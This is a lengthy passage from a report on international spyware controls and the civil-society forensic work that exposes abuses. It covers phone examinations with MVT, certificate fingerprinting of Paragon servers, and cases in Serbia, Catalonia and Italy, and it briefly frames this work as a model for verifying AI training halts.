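# Civil-society forensic investigations as a check on spyware restrictions, and what they imply for AI training halts

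## The rules on spyware and why nobody inspects compliance

Commercial spyware secretly takes data from a phone or computer. Private firms sell it, mostly to governments. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. Once Pegasus is on a phone, whoever controls it can read messages, copy files and switch on the microphone. The vendor is the firm that sells the spyware, the operator is the customer that uses it, usually a police force or an intelligence service, and the target is the person whose device the operator attacks. Governments buy spyware to pursue terrorists and organised crime, but some have also used it against journalists, opposition politicians and human rights defenders.

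According to Chatham House (2024), many states, including their militaries and intelligence agencies, now buy intrusion tools instead of building and maintaining their own, and states frequently use these tools in ways that violate international human rights law. UK intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", Panagiotopoulos (2026) reported in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*. Diplomats use this term, shortened to CCICs, for spyware, software vulnerabilities, hackers for hire and related services.

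States have responded with export controls, limits on their own purchases and voluntary codes, but no international body has the authority to inspect a vendor's customer list or check whose phones an intelligence agency has hacked. Most of what the public knows about abuses has come from researchers who examine phones and trace servers, and from leaks such as the company records that a hacker took from the Italian vendor Hacking Team in 2015.

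How well this arrangement has worked also matters for AI governance. Some proposals call for a training halt, in which states or companies would stop training AI systems above a stated scale or capability. If a halt had weak inspectors or none, outsiders would have to catch violators, work they have been doing on spyware for more than a decade.

### The Wassenaar controls

The oldest of the international rules is an entry on an export control list. The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and control their export under national laws. In December 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software". To meet the definition, software must avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either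 extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a running program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The members control the tools for making and using software that fits this definition, but not the software itself. The controls cover the systems and programs with which an operator generates, delivers and commands the intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. A vendor therefore needs a licence to export a complete surveillance platform, but a traveller doesn't need one to carry an infected phone abroad. Security researchers objected that the entry on technology would also cover ordinary defensive work, such as sending details of a newly found flaw to a colleague abroad. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States, which had withdrawn a first draft of its own rule after the same objections,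 brought the controls into effect only in March 2022.

A vendor applies for a licence to the authorities of the state it exports from, which can grant it, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The Arrangement is not a treaty, and each member makes its own decisions. Members tell each other in confidence about certain refusals and, for the more sensitive goods, about certain licences they have granted, but one member's refusal does not oblige another to refuse the same buyer. The small secretariat in Vienna supports the members' meetings and has no inspectors.

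Even if every member reported every licence promptly and honestly, the other members would not know whose phones a buyer had attacked, because the exchange covers only sales. Israel, where NSO Group is based, is not a member, although it has incorporated the Wassenaar list into its national law.

### Rules with legal force

A Wassenaar entry binds a company only once a legislature or government has written it into law. In the European Union that law is Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021 and contains the common control list. A firm may also need a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the national authority informs it that the product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A firm that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authority.

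The regulation also comes closer to inspection than anything else in this field. Member states must empower their authorities to check that exporters obey the rules, and those powers may include entering an exporter's premises. But these officials work for the same state that issued the licence, and they do not have to tell other states or the public about their visits. Their powers also end at the border, and the spyware's operator is usually in another country.

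The United States regulates spyware through two instruments. The first is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not send specified goods, software or technology without a licence. The department added NSO Group and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, in November 2021, and four companies of the Intellexa group, which sells the Predator spyware, in July 2023. A listing makes it harder for a vendor to buy American technology but does not forbid the vendor to sell spyware. NSO Group was still on the list at the end of 2025, and in July 2026 Panagiotopoulos was still reporting that critics worried the company could use international talks to soften the effect of sanctions.

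Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant counterintelligence or security risks to the United States, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government. Agencies may still use spyware that doesn't pose these risks, and the executive branch itself decides whether a product does. President Trump had not revoked the order by the end of 2025.

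### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to get governments, companies, academics and civil society to agree on how the whole market should behave. It first produced a declaration, which the UK government (2025) describes as non-binding. A conference in Paris in April 2025 led to the second document, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which the UK government published. The Code is voluntary and also non-binding. Twenty-five states supported it at first, and 27 did by July 2026. That is a little over a quarter of the number of countries that UK intelligence believes are buyers.

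Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, found in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (2025) that the Code's supporters include states whose governments had already abused spyware (Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland) and several that are or were home to vendors. Their support could be read as hypocrisy, or as a sign that the Code has reached some of the right governments. Israel and Spain did not join, and neither did India, where vendors are also based. The Process also does not cover tools that governments develop for themselves.

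Some of the commitments are definite on paper. Supporting states agree to weigh the risk of internal repression when they license exports, to limit each licence to a specific end-user and a defined lawful purpose, and to have a court, a legislature or another independent authority review their own use of CCICs. Other commitments are vague. The UK government's text lists 47 numbered practices under the headings of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency, and 17 of them begin with some form of the words "exploring opportunities". A government can claim to have explored an opportunity after holding one meeting on the subject, so it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that it had broken such a commitment.

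The central term, "irresponsible use", is also vague. States define it as use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace without appropriate safeguards, or that is inconsistent with international law or the United Nations framework on state behaviour, "with due regard to domestic law where relevant". Paulus finds that the text does not say what follows when a practice is lawful at home but violates internationally recognised human rights. Anyone who wants to show that a supporter has departed from the Code faces this difficulty before examining any phones.

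In the Code's closing paragraph, the supporters say they "intend to regularly review progress", but they name no reviewer, timetable or consequence for a state that ignores its commitments. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that without an accountability mechanism, the Code becomes "a mere declaration of intent". She also doubted that governments would accept such a mechanism voluntarily, since many, especially those with less well-resourced militaries and intelligence services, regard these tools as important to national security.

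Paulus's proposal is modest by the standards of arms control. A consortium of civil society groups and academics, funded by the industry and the governments behind the Process, would record both violations of the Code and steps to carry it out. Governments would write national reports and fill in a common survey, and a secretariat, if the states created one, would publish anonymised evaluations of the answers. This would produce far better information than exists now. But the government reports and surveys would include only what governments chose to disclose, and readers of an anonymised evaluation could not tell which state fell short. Paulus thinks it extremely unlikely that the supporters, who are mostly allies, would publicly accuse one another, so she leaves that to civil society.

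Nineteen months after the Code appeared, Allison Pytlak, who directs the cyber program at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that countries were taking national steps but that nobody had a clear and coherent way to track them, and that there "isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism" (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Britain and France do run quarterly workshops for the supporting governments and intend to monitor progress, according to Panagiotopoulos. The gap Pytlak describes is more basic than a lack of inspection, because governments have to report what they did before anyone can judge whether they kept their promises.

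### What the Code offers to outside researchers

Three paragraphs of the Code directly concern outsiders. In paragraph 11.a.iii, states undertake to encourage industry, civil society and academia to keep researching CCICs, including their technical attributes and effects on human rights. Paragraph 11.a.ii refers to "identifying opportunities to better support and protect" independent threat researchers, including from lawsuits meant to intimidate them. Paragraph 8.e.iv refers to exploring opportunities for reporting mechanisms through which individuals or groups can raise concerns about irresponsible use.

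Paulus reads the second of these as a commitment to protect researchers from intimidatory litigation. The wording is weaker than that, because it refers only to looking for opportunities to protect them. None of the three gives researchers a right of access. They cannot demand a vendor's customer list, an export licence or an agency's authorisation records. The reporting mechanism in paragraph 8.e.iv, where a state creates one, would pass complaints to the authorities without obliging them to answer.

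The Code may make the work harder. States also say in it that they will explore controls on researchers who contract with governments, to keep offensive skills away from irresponsible buyers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* warns that such language could lead to restrictive licensing of legitimate security research. It also notes that the Code does not prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware.

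### The industry guidelines of November 2026

The third Pall Mall conference produced guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that representatives of 43 countries attended and 14 governments endorsed the text. The Greek news site Dnews, in *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* ("Greece did not co-sign the international rules on spyware"), lists the endorsing governments: Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fifteen of the 27 states behind the earlier Code, including Greece, did not endorse the guidelines, and Martin found no clear reason why.

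Under the guidelines, firms that develop, sell or finance CCICs should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. They should also "consider" remedies for victims. Starks describes recommendations to check compliance and continuously monitor who can use the capabilities. Dnews adds that firms should log and investigate complaints, check how customers use the product, and report possible illegality to the relevant authorities. A firm that does none of this faces no penalty, but governments are meant to put pressure on firms as buyers and as issuers of export licences.

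Vendors that fully followed the guidelines would know much more about abuse than they now admit to knowing, but the public might not learn any of it. The vendor checks its own customer and passes its findings to a state authority, which may be the one that licensed the sale or one that works with the agency under suspicion. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Starks that civil society groups had argued for guidelines that went further, with mandatory technical kill switches, greater transparency and stronger due diligence. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre called on states to guarantee that victims are notified.

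That last demand also reveals a practical gap in the Code. Supporting states undertake to provide procedures, where necessary, for people who claim redress for irresponsible use, but they do not undertake to tell people that an operator has infected their phones. People who do not know about an infection will not claim redress for it.

Governments have a deeper reason for keeping inspectors out than reluctance to spend money or offend an ally. The rules permit some uses of spyware and condemn others, so finding Pegasus at an intelligence agency would show only that the agency was a customer, which may be lawful. To judge whether the agency had behaved responsibly, an inspector would need to know whom it had targeted, on what grounds and with whose approval. These details are among the information that intelligence services guard most closely. A complete ban would be easier to inspect, because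 having the software would itself be an offence, but none of the agreements described here is a complete ban.

### Who investigates, and what they can establish

Finding abuses has fallen to a small number of organisations. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examines the devices of suspected targets and traces the servers behind spyware. Amnesty International's Security Lab does similar work and has published its phone-examination tool for others to use. Access Now runs a helpline for activists and journalists who have a suspicious message or device. Journalists contribute documents and sources, and trace shell companies.

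Apple, WhatsApp and Google can look for signs of attack across very large numbers of accounts, which none of these groups can do. The companies send threat notifications, which warn users that they were probably targets of spyware, and many forensic investigations start from such a warning. The companies also have an interest in defending their products, which spyware makes look unsafe, and WhatsApp has sued NSO Group. They choose how much of their evidence to share.

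The claims these investigators can make depend on which of four tasks they have completed. One task is detection, which means establishing that spyware was on a phone or that a spyware server is running somewhere on the internet. When a journalist brings a phone to Citizen Lab, for example, the investigators search it for forensic indicators, which are traces, such as a process name or a server address, that earlier work has tied to a particular product.

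Attribution means linking the infection to a vendor and then to an operator. When a vendor sells the same code to twenty governments, the code leaves similar traces on the phones of all their targets. An investigator may therefore be sure that the software was Pegasus but have only circumstantial evidence of which agency used it.

To prove a breach, investigators must identify who was responsible and which specific law, licence or agreement their conduct violated. Spying on a journalist may be an abuse without breaking export rules or the law of the country where it happens. To show that a vendor violated its export licence, investigators need the licence's terms, which governments seldom publish. A forensic report can therefore be correct in every technical detail and still leave open whether anyone broke a rule that an authority would enforce.

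Confirming compliance is the hardest of the four and the one arms controllers mainly want from verification, the process by which parties to a rule judge whether the others are keeping it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their relevant facilities and international inspectors visit them, so a government can point to evidence that it has kept its promises. An equivalent inspector for spyware would be able to read a vendor's full customer list, the logs of an operator's system and the legal authorisation for each target. Citizen Lab and its peers instead start with people who suspect an attack or have received a warning, and they examine the devices those people agree to hand over.

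## Examining a phone for spyware

Many examinations start with a threat notification from Apple, which has sent them since 2021. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) reproduces the text Apple sent to iPhone users in 92 countries in April 2024. Apple wrote that it had detected an attack with "mercenary spyware", its term for commercial spyware, and that the attacker was probably targeting the recipient "because of who you are or what you do". It had "high confidence" in the warning, though it could never be absolutely certain. Apple doesn't name the spyware or the government behind an attack. It also doesn't explain what triggered the warning, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection in the future.

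Other people come forward because of a suspicious message or a phone that behaves oddly. In February 2025, two journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network received Viber messages from an unknown Serbian number. The messages linked to a Serbian-language domain, which Amnesty's Security Lab connected to Pegasus "with high confidence", according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). A year earlier, Serbian police took a local journalist, Slaviša Milanov, to a station after a traffic stop. He left his phone at reception at the officers' request, and when he got it back, its data and Wi-Fi were off. Milanov knew this could be a sign of hacking and contacted the Security Lab. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reports that the lab found traces of a product from Cellebrite, whose tools unlock phones and extract their data.

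Local groups often put people who may have been targeted in touch with forensic investigators. Two members of Serbian civil society went to the SHARE Foundation, a local digital rights organisation, after Apple warned them in October 2023. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2023) describes how SHARE then arranged for the Security Lab and Access Now's helpline to check both phones independently.

If the recipient of a warning doesn't recognise it, evidence may be lost before the phone is examined, because a phone's logs do not last indefinitely. Apple warned Rade Bajić, who had worked on a corruption case at Serbia's organised-crime prosecutor's office, on 13 August 2026 and again two weeks later. He told the BBC's Serbian service, in an interview republished in Oslobođenje's *Citizen Lab* (2026), that he understood the message only on 2 September, almost three weeks after the first warning,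 when he watched student protesters describe the same warning at a press conference. He reported it to his superiors, received no response he considered adequate, and then approached the forensic groups.

### Consent and copying the evidence

A phone contains private messages and, if it belongs to a journalist, the names of sources. Investigators therefore agree with the owner on what they will copy, who will see it and whether they may publish the result. The licence for Amnesty's forensic software allows people to use it only with the consent of the person whose data they extract.

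Consent also limits what the public learns. In *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), Citizen Lab confirmed the infection, at the student's request, but withheld the student's name and the exact date and time. This protects the student but prevents outsiders from checking whether the infection coincided with, for example, a particular meeting or arrest.

Investigators then copy the evidence and work from the copy. For an iPhone, they usually ask for an encrypted backup, because unencrypted backups omit some records, including browsing history. They may also ask the owner to generate a sysdiagnose, a bundle of system logs that engineers use to trace faults. A second laboratory can later analyse the same files without the phone.

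### Matching traces and building a timeline

Many investigators process these files with the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT). Amnesty International's *Tech Guide* describes it as open-source software that Amnesty developed and maintains with other organisations. MVT decodes the databases and logs in a backup, many of which a person could not read directly. It compares the web addresses, process names, email accounts and file names it finds with a list of forensic indicators, and flags any matches. It also sorts the dated records into a single timeline.

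The timeline lets an investigator see whether events follow the sequence expected in an attack. Some of the iPhones that Amnesty examined in 2021 had looked up an unfamiliar iMessage account shortly before running a program with a name associated with Pegasus. Amnesty confirmed that recent versions of Apple's software contained no legitimate programs with such names. The account lookup alone would have shown only that a stranger had made contact, but the fact that the program ran showed that the attack had worked.

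How much a match proves depends on the trace. If a text message contains a link to a Pegasus domain, somebody tried to infect the phone, but the owner may never have opened the link. If the phone's records of which programs have used the network include a Pegasus process, that is evidence of an infection.

Some of the best evidence has come from a mistake in how Pegasus erased its traces. An iPhone keeps program names in one table of a database and the amount of data each program has used in another. Pegasus deleted its name from the first table but left its entries in the second. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021), in *FORCEDENTRY*, used this flaw to link an attack to NSO Group, because they had seen it only with Pegasus. They had re-examined a backup of a Saudi activist's phone and found the files that carried the attack, disguised as GIF images. They sent the files to Apple,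 which released a fix on the day they published.

One infected phone can thus help investigators examine many others. Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* reports that, after finding infections among Mexican human rights workers, investigators were able to identify at least three methods that NSO's customers had used to infect iPhones around the world in 2022. Traces can also connect two targets. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that logs showed two journalists' phones had contacted the same server for Graphite, spyware from another vendor, Paragon.

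### Why iPhones and Android phones keep different traces

An iPhone backup includes several system databases that record which programs have run and used the network, sometimes over months or years. Android keeps much less of this. Its main system log has a fixed size, so new entries soon replace old ones, and an ordinary backup contains few system records. Manufacturers also modify Android differently, so an investigator can't expect the same files on every phone. AndroidQF, a companion to MVT, collects what is available, such as text messages and a list of installed apps.

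The difference was plain in the Pegasus Project of July 2021, an investigation by news organisations that the journalism non-profit Forbidden Stories coordinated with technical help from Amnesty. The journalists had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected as of interest. Amnesty examined 67 phones belonging to people on the list and found traces of Pegasus on 37. It concluded that operators had infected 23 of these and tried to infect the other 14. The results for the remaining 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

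Fifteen of the 67 phones ran Android. Amnesty found no successful infections among them, although three showed signs of an attempt, such as a message with a Pegasus link. The Android phones did not keep the kind of records that most of the iPhone findings relied on, so this result does not show that Android was safer.

Investigators have had more success with Android spyware that someone installs by hand. NoviSpy, which Amnesty discovered in Serbia in 2024, is an app, and its files remain on the phone where a forensic tool can find them. Installing it requires physical access to the phone, so the owner can often say when that might have happened. Amnesty found NoviSpy on Milanov's phone, among others.

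### Why investigators keep some indicators secret

Amnesty published indicators for NoviSpy so that others could search for it. By 2026 there was a new version. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) quotes Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads the Security Lab, as saying that the spyware's developers had made specific efforts to avoid detection by security experts. Nobody has shown that the developers worked from Amnesty's published list, but they or any other vendor could read such a list and change the indicators on it, and some, such as process names, are easy to change.

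Citizen Lab and Amnesty publish some indicators of spyware and keep others for their own examinations. MVT's developers warn that the public indicators are not enough to establish that a phone is clean. A person who checks a phone at home may find no match where one of the laboratories would find several.

Readers cannot repeat a test when investigators do not publish the indicators they searched for. They have to rely on a second laboratory that has access to those indicators, and few laboratories do.

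### The Serbian cases of 2026

Student-led protests against corruption began in Serbia in November 2024, after a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people. Vicens (2026) reported for Reuters that Apple sent warnings to people in 110 countries in August 2026. Twelve recipients in Serbia contacted SHARE. On 2 September, SHARE announced that at least 14 people in the country had been targets of advanced spyware since the start of the year.

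Citizen Lab wrote that all 14 had received Apple notifications, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) repeated this. According to SHARE, however, only 12 people had received warnings. SHARE found the other two cases through its own forensic work, which revealed the new version of NoviSpy. The figure of 14 therefore combines two kinds of evidence, and investigators had confirmed an infection in only three of the cases at that point.

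One was the student whose name Citizen Lab withheld. After the student received a warning, Citizen Lab analysed forensic traces from the iPhone and confirmed that an operator had infected it with Pegasus through iMessage. The attack was zero-click, meaning it required no action by the target. Citizen Lab found "high-confidence indicators of infection" from December 2025 and January 2026 and noted that there might have been other infections. Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab had confirmed.

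Citizen Lab believes that Apple had fixed the flaw by version 18.4.1 of its software, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to April 2025. If both are right, the student's phone was running software more than seven months out of date at the time of the attack, and an update could have blocked it. Running software that old is fairly common and does not weaken the finding.

The evidence for the two NoviSpy findings differs. Police had confiscated one of the phones from a student during questioning, and Amnesty confirmed SHARE's analysis of it. The Record's *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (2026) describes Amnesty's work as a peer review. Investigators found the same spyware on a second phone after the television station Informer broadcast private Viber messages from it.

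For the other eleven people, the only public evidence in September was Apple's warning. SHARE advised treating their phones as "presumed infected", which is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to keep using a phone but is not a forensic result. One of the eleven, Radomir Lazović, was an opposition member of parliament, and SHARE said analysts were still trying to determine whether the attack on him had succeeded. Ognjen Rašić, a student whose phone was also still under examination, suspected Pegasus because he had never been in police custody, which a NoviSpy installation would probably have required. His reasoning helps to rule out NoviSpy but doesn't establish that Pegasus was on his phone.

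In October investigators named two more targets. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), Citizen Lab reported "with high confidence" that an operator had used Pegasus during 2026 to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. SHARE said it was a zero-click attack, in a statement quoted in Mašina's *Rektor Đokić i Tužilaštvo na meti špijunskog softvera* ("Rector Đokić and the Prosecutor's Office Targeted by Spyware", 2026). The two organisations confirmed the hack by analysing the phone after Đokić approached them.

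The evidence is weaker for Bajić, the second of the two men. He had received Apple's warnings, but he and Citizen Lab said they could not establish with certainty whether anyone had hacked his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says*. Apple confirmed that it had sent a batch of warnings on 13 August but did not directly answer questions about either man.

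The published totals also vary. *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) gives at least 15 targets for the year. *Nach der Serbien-Wahl* ("After the Serbian Election"; Kosmo, 2026) gives at least 16 but warns against treating them all as confirmed Pegasus infections. Adding both October cases to September's 14 gives 16.

Journalists also changed the strength of the findings. Citizen Lab calls an Apple notification a high-confidence indicator that someone targeted a phone. The BBC's Serbian service wrote that such notifications indicate with high reliability that a phone was infected, which is a stronger claim. Neither Apple nor Citizen Lab attaches a percentage to "high confidence", so readers need to check whether the confidence refers to an attempt, an infection, or the identity of the software.

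Starks notes that investigators rarely determine who used Pegasus in a given case. The NoviSpy cases offer more evidence of who used the spyware, because police had held one of the phones. In 2024 Amnesty had also found that the earlier version was set up to send stolen data to an internet address belonging to Serbia's Security Information Agency, the BIA. SHARE and Amnesty both judged that the evidence pointed to the Serbian authorities.

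### When an examination finds nothing

A distinctive trace of Pegasus has few innocent explanations if it appears in the right place on a phone and at a plausible time. Finding no trace does not rule out an infection. The phone may have overwritten the relevant logs, or the owner may have reset or replaced it. Some spyware deletes its own records, and investigators may have no indicators for a new version.

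A routine software update can destroy evidence. Some investigators used an iPhone file called shutdown.log, which listed programs still running when the phone restarted and sometimes preserved the names of Pegasus processes. The security company iVerify reported in October 2025 that Apple's iOS 26 overwrote the file at each restart instead of adding to it, as earlier versions had.

Suppose, for illustration, that operators have infected 50 of 100 phones, and that an examination finds 60% of infections and never flags a clean phone. Investigators would find 30 infections and miss 20, so 20 of the 70 phones that showed no trace, or 29%, would be infected. Nobody knows the real detection rate, because measuring it would require a large set of phones already known to be infected.

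Examiners can also find signs of an attack without being able to identify the spyware. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, researchers in the 2023 Serbian cases found signs of an attack and described the method as "consistent" with earlier uses of Pegasus, but had too few traces to say definitively which spyware was used.

False positives are also possible. A phone can contain a record of a suspicious domain because its owner looked it up after reading about it, and an indicator list can include something harmless by mistake. Someone could also plant a record in a backup. Investigators guard against false positives by looking for several traces that agree and by asking a second laboratory to examine the files.

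### The Catalan dispute and the vendors' denials

The most sustained criticism of the method followed an April 2022 report by Citizen Lab. Citizen Lab had identified at least 65 people connected with Catalan politics and civil society who were targeted with spyware, nearly all with Pegasus, and said it had forensically confirmed 51 infections. It found strong circumstantial evidence of a link to the Spanish authorities but did not conclusively attribute the attacks to them.

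José Javier Olivas Osuna, a political scientist at Spain's National Distance Education University, criticised how Citizen Lab had recruited participants, including the role of a co-author whom he considered close to the independence movement. He also objected that Citizen Lab had not published enough data for others to check its results. Jonathan Scott, an American security researcher, alleged that the forensic method produced false positives.

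People who already suspected an attack were more likely to come forward, so the criticism of recruitment matters for estimating how common spyware was in Catalonia. But that bias can't explain why a phone's logs contain a Pegasus process. The complaint about unpublished data is harder to dismiss. Citizen Lab says that publishing the data would expose participants' private information and help NSO avoid detection. Both are good reasons, but outside readers still can't repeat the analysis.

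Vendors and governments have mostly responded with general denials. NSO says its spyware is for fighting terrorism and crime and that it stops any abuses it discovers, Starks reports. It dismissed the Catalan findings as false and did not answer The Record's questions about Serbia in 2026. The BIA called the Serbian findings "trivial sensationalism" and accused the people behind them of serving foreign intelligence services. In these responses, neither NSO nor the BIA offered another explanation for the traces, and neither has let outsiders examine its records.

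Amnesty and Citizen Lab have checked parts of each other's work. In 2021, Citizen Lab reviewed Amnesty's method and found signs of infection in copies of data from four iPhones. Amnesty later examined a sample of Citizen Lab's Catalan cases and confirmed the traces of Pegasus. These checks would catch a careless error but are unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts both groups, because the two work closely together and both campaign against spyware abuse.

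France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, provided a more independent test, since it had no obvious interest in supporting Amnesty. After Amnesty reported Pegasus on the phones of journalists in France, ANSSI examined the phones of three journalists, two at the news site Mediapart and one at the broadcaster France 24, and also found traces of the spyware.

In May 2022 the director of Spain's intelligence service, Paz Esteban, told a closed parliamentary committee that the service had spied on 18 people in the independence movement with a judge's approval, according to Spanish press accounts. Spain's ombudsman reviewed the authorisations and concluded that the service had followed the law. Esteban's reported statement supports Citizen Lab's suspicion about who was responsible in some of its cases, but it doesn't explain the others or test the forensic evidence from any individual phone.

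## Tracing spyware servers and naming likely customers

Spyware servers offer clues about who operates the spyware, which examining a phone seldom does. Spyware has to send the data it collects somewhere, so its operator needs servers that phones can reach over the internet. Outsiders can usually reach those servers too and record how they respond.

Investigators begin with one server already linked to spyware, perhaps because an infected phone contacted it, and look for anything unusual in its responses. TLS certificates are especially useful. A server presents a certificate when a device opens an encrypted connection, and its fields include the owner's name, the issuer and the period of validity. Most websites get their certificates from a recognised issuer, but anyone can generate and sign their own. If a vendor does this with the same script for all its customers, the certificates will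 tend to have fields filled in or left blank in the same unusual way. Investigators use that pattern as a server fingerprint and search for it in the records of companies such as Censys, which continually scans the internet and stores the results.

Some of the servers that match a spyware fingerprint are cloud servers that the vendor or its customers rent to communicate with infected phones. These reveal little about the customer, who can rent them in almost any country and abandon them if someone notices. Others appear to be on the customer's premises, connected through a local telecoms company. Their IP addresses suggest a country, and the registration records sometimes include a name. In 2014, Citizen Lab used server fingerprints to map suspected customers of Hacking Team, and outsiders could later check the map against the company's leaked records.

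### The Paragon map

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, sells the spyware Graphite. The company has presented itself as a more careful vendor than NSO Group, and one of its executives told Forbes in 2021 that authoritarian governments would never be customers. *Virtue or Vice?*, published in March 2025, was Citizen Lab's first investigation of the company.

The investigation began in 2024, when a collaborator told Citizen Lab about a single domain name. The server behind it returned several self-signed certificates with missing information and a distinctive naming scheme. Citizen Lab wrote a fingerprint that required, among other things, a validity period of exactly 365 days, names in a particular format and the absence of several common fields. The fingerprint matched 150 certificates on Censys, about half of them in use on servers, mostly at cloud companies. Citizen Lab called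 these servers Tier 1 and expected infected phones to contact them. The number of certificates doesn't measure the number of customers or targets.

Two of the Tier 1 addresses had also returned a different kind of certificate. One of them, in Israel, returned both kinds between July and September 2023. Citizen Lab wrote a fingerprint for the second kind and found 47 matches, each with a near-identical twin. Many of the servers with these certificates, which it called Tier 2, used addresses from local telecoms companies, so Citizen Lab suspected they were on the premises of Paragon and its customers.

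The name Paragon first came from a group of neighbouring Israeli addresses that returned Tier 2 certificates. In late 2020 and early 2021, some of these addresses had also returned certificates labelled "dashboard" and a web page titled "Paragon". A search for a related label found a certificate from November 2019 with the organisation name "Graphite". Citizen Lab describes the evidence as strong but circumstantial, which seems right. A forger could have put the word "Paragon" on a web page, but would have had to do so on these addresses years before the investigation began.

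Citizen Lab then listed suspected customer deployments in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. The certificates contained apparent codenames, which outside Israel began with the same letter as the country, such as "astra" in Australia and "cap" in Canada. Another eleven addresses were at a data centre in Germany, but Citizen Lab left Germany off its list because labels such as "management" suggested that Paragon itself was renting the space.

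Citizen Lab published its fingerprints, so outsiders can repeat this part of the work, unlike an examination that relies on secret forensic indicators. They will find fewer matches as certificates expire, unless they use historical scan data. Paragon's newer deployments also appear to use less revealing codenames, such as "sincere-cookie".

### A police address in Ontario

After linking the "cap" deployment to Canada, Citizen Lab tried to identify the agency using it. The deployment's IP address belonged to a customer registered as "Integrated Communications". In the North American IP address registry, Citizen Lab found five more Canadian customers with that name, all in Ontario. One gave the street address of the Ontario Provincial Police headquarters. The others gave addresses that included what appeared to be a shared warehouse, a strip mall, a brewery and an apartment.

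Citizen Lab concluded that the police force was a potential Paragon customer, but the police address and the Paragon certificate belonged to different registrations. The inference depends on the same organisation being behind both of those "Integrated Communications" entries. That is plausible, since the name is rare in the registry and a brewery is an unlikely place for a communications customer, but the registry does not confirm it.

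Court records give this some support, showing that the force used spyware belonging to Canada's federal police to infect a phone during a 2019 investigation. The federal police have refused to name their supplier, so the records show that the force was interested in spyware but don't connect the force to Paragon.

### From the map to phones in Italy

Citizen Lab suspected that Paragon's customers were infecting phones through WhatsApp, so it shared the details of its map with Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Meta told Citizen Lab that these details were pivotal to Meta's own investigation. WhatsApp found and blocked a zero-click attack, which it attributed to Paragon. On 31 January 2025, it notified the holders of about 90 accounts that it believed operators had targeted.

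Three Italians who received notices let Citizen Lab examine their Android phones. Francesco Cancellato edits the news site Fanpage.it, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia founded Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab looked for a trace it calls BIGPRETZEL, which it believes is unique to Graphite. Caccia's phone had traces from seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025, and Casarini's had one from 23 December. Citizen Lab found no trace on Cancellato's phone, but this did not rule out an infection because Android logs are patchy.

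WhatsApp told Citizen Lab that it also associated BIGPRETZEL with Paragon. This is stronger evidence than Citizen Lab's attribution alone, because WhatsApp could study the attack on its own systems. But the two attributions are not fully independent, since Citizen Lab's map had helped WhatsApp find the attack.

Citizen Lab was more cautious about David Yambio, a refugee advocate who works closely with Casarini and Caccia. Apple had warned him in November 2024. Citizen Lab found signs of an attempted infection on his iPhone from June 2024, and Apple confirmed that these signs matched an attack it had since blocked. His associates were Paragon targets, but Citizen Lab could not technically link the traces to any particular spyware, so it did not attribute the attack to Paragon.

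Paragon said that a summary of the findings contained "several inaccuracies" but would not say what they were.

Italy was missing from the map of suspected customers because the search of scan records had not identified a deployment there, even though the Italian government had admitted being a customer and Citizen Lab had found Graphite on two phones in the country. Citizen Lab said that no scanning service has a complete history of the internet and that some customers probably hid their servers from scans. A country's absence from such a map is therefore very weak evidence that its government is not a customer. WhatsApp's notifications to the Italian targets gave investigators a reason to look at Italy that the map did not.

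### What the Italian authorities confirmed

The Italian government denied knowledge of the affair on 6 February 2025. On 12 February a minister confirmed that the government was a Paragon customer but denied that the intelligence services had spied on the known targets. The same day, the head of the foreign intelligence service, AISE, told a classified parliamentary hearing that his agency had used Graphite, though not against journalists or activists. On 19 February the government told parliament that anything it had not yet disclosed was classified.

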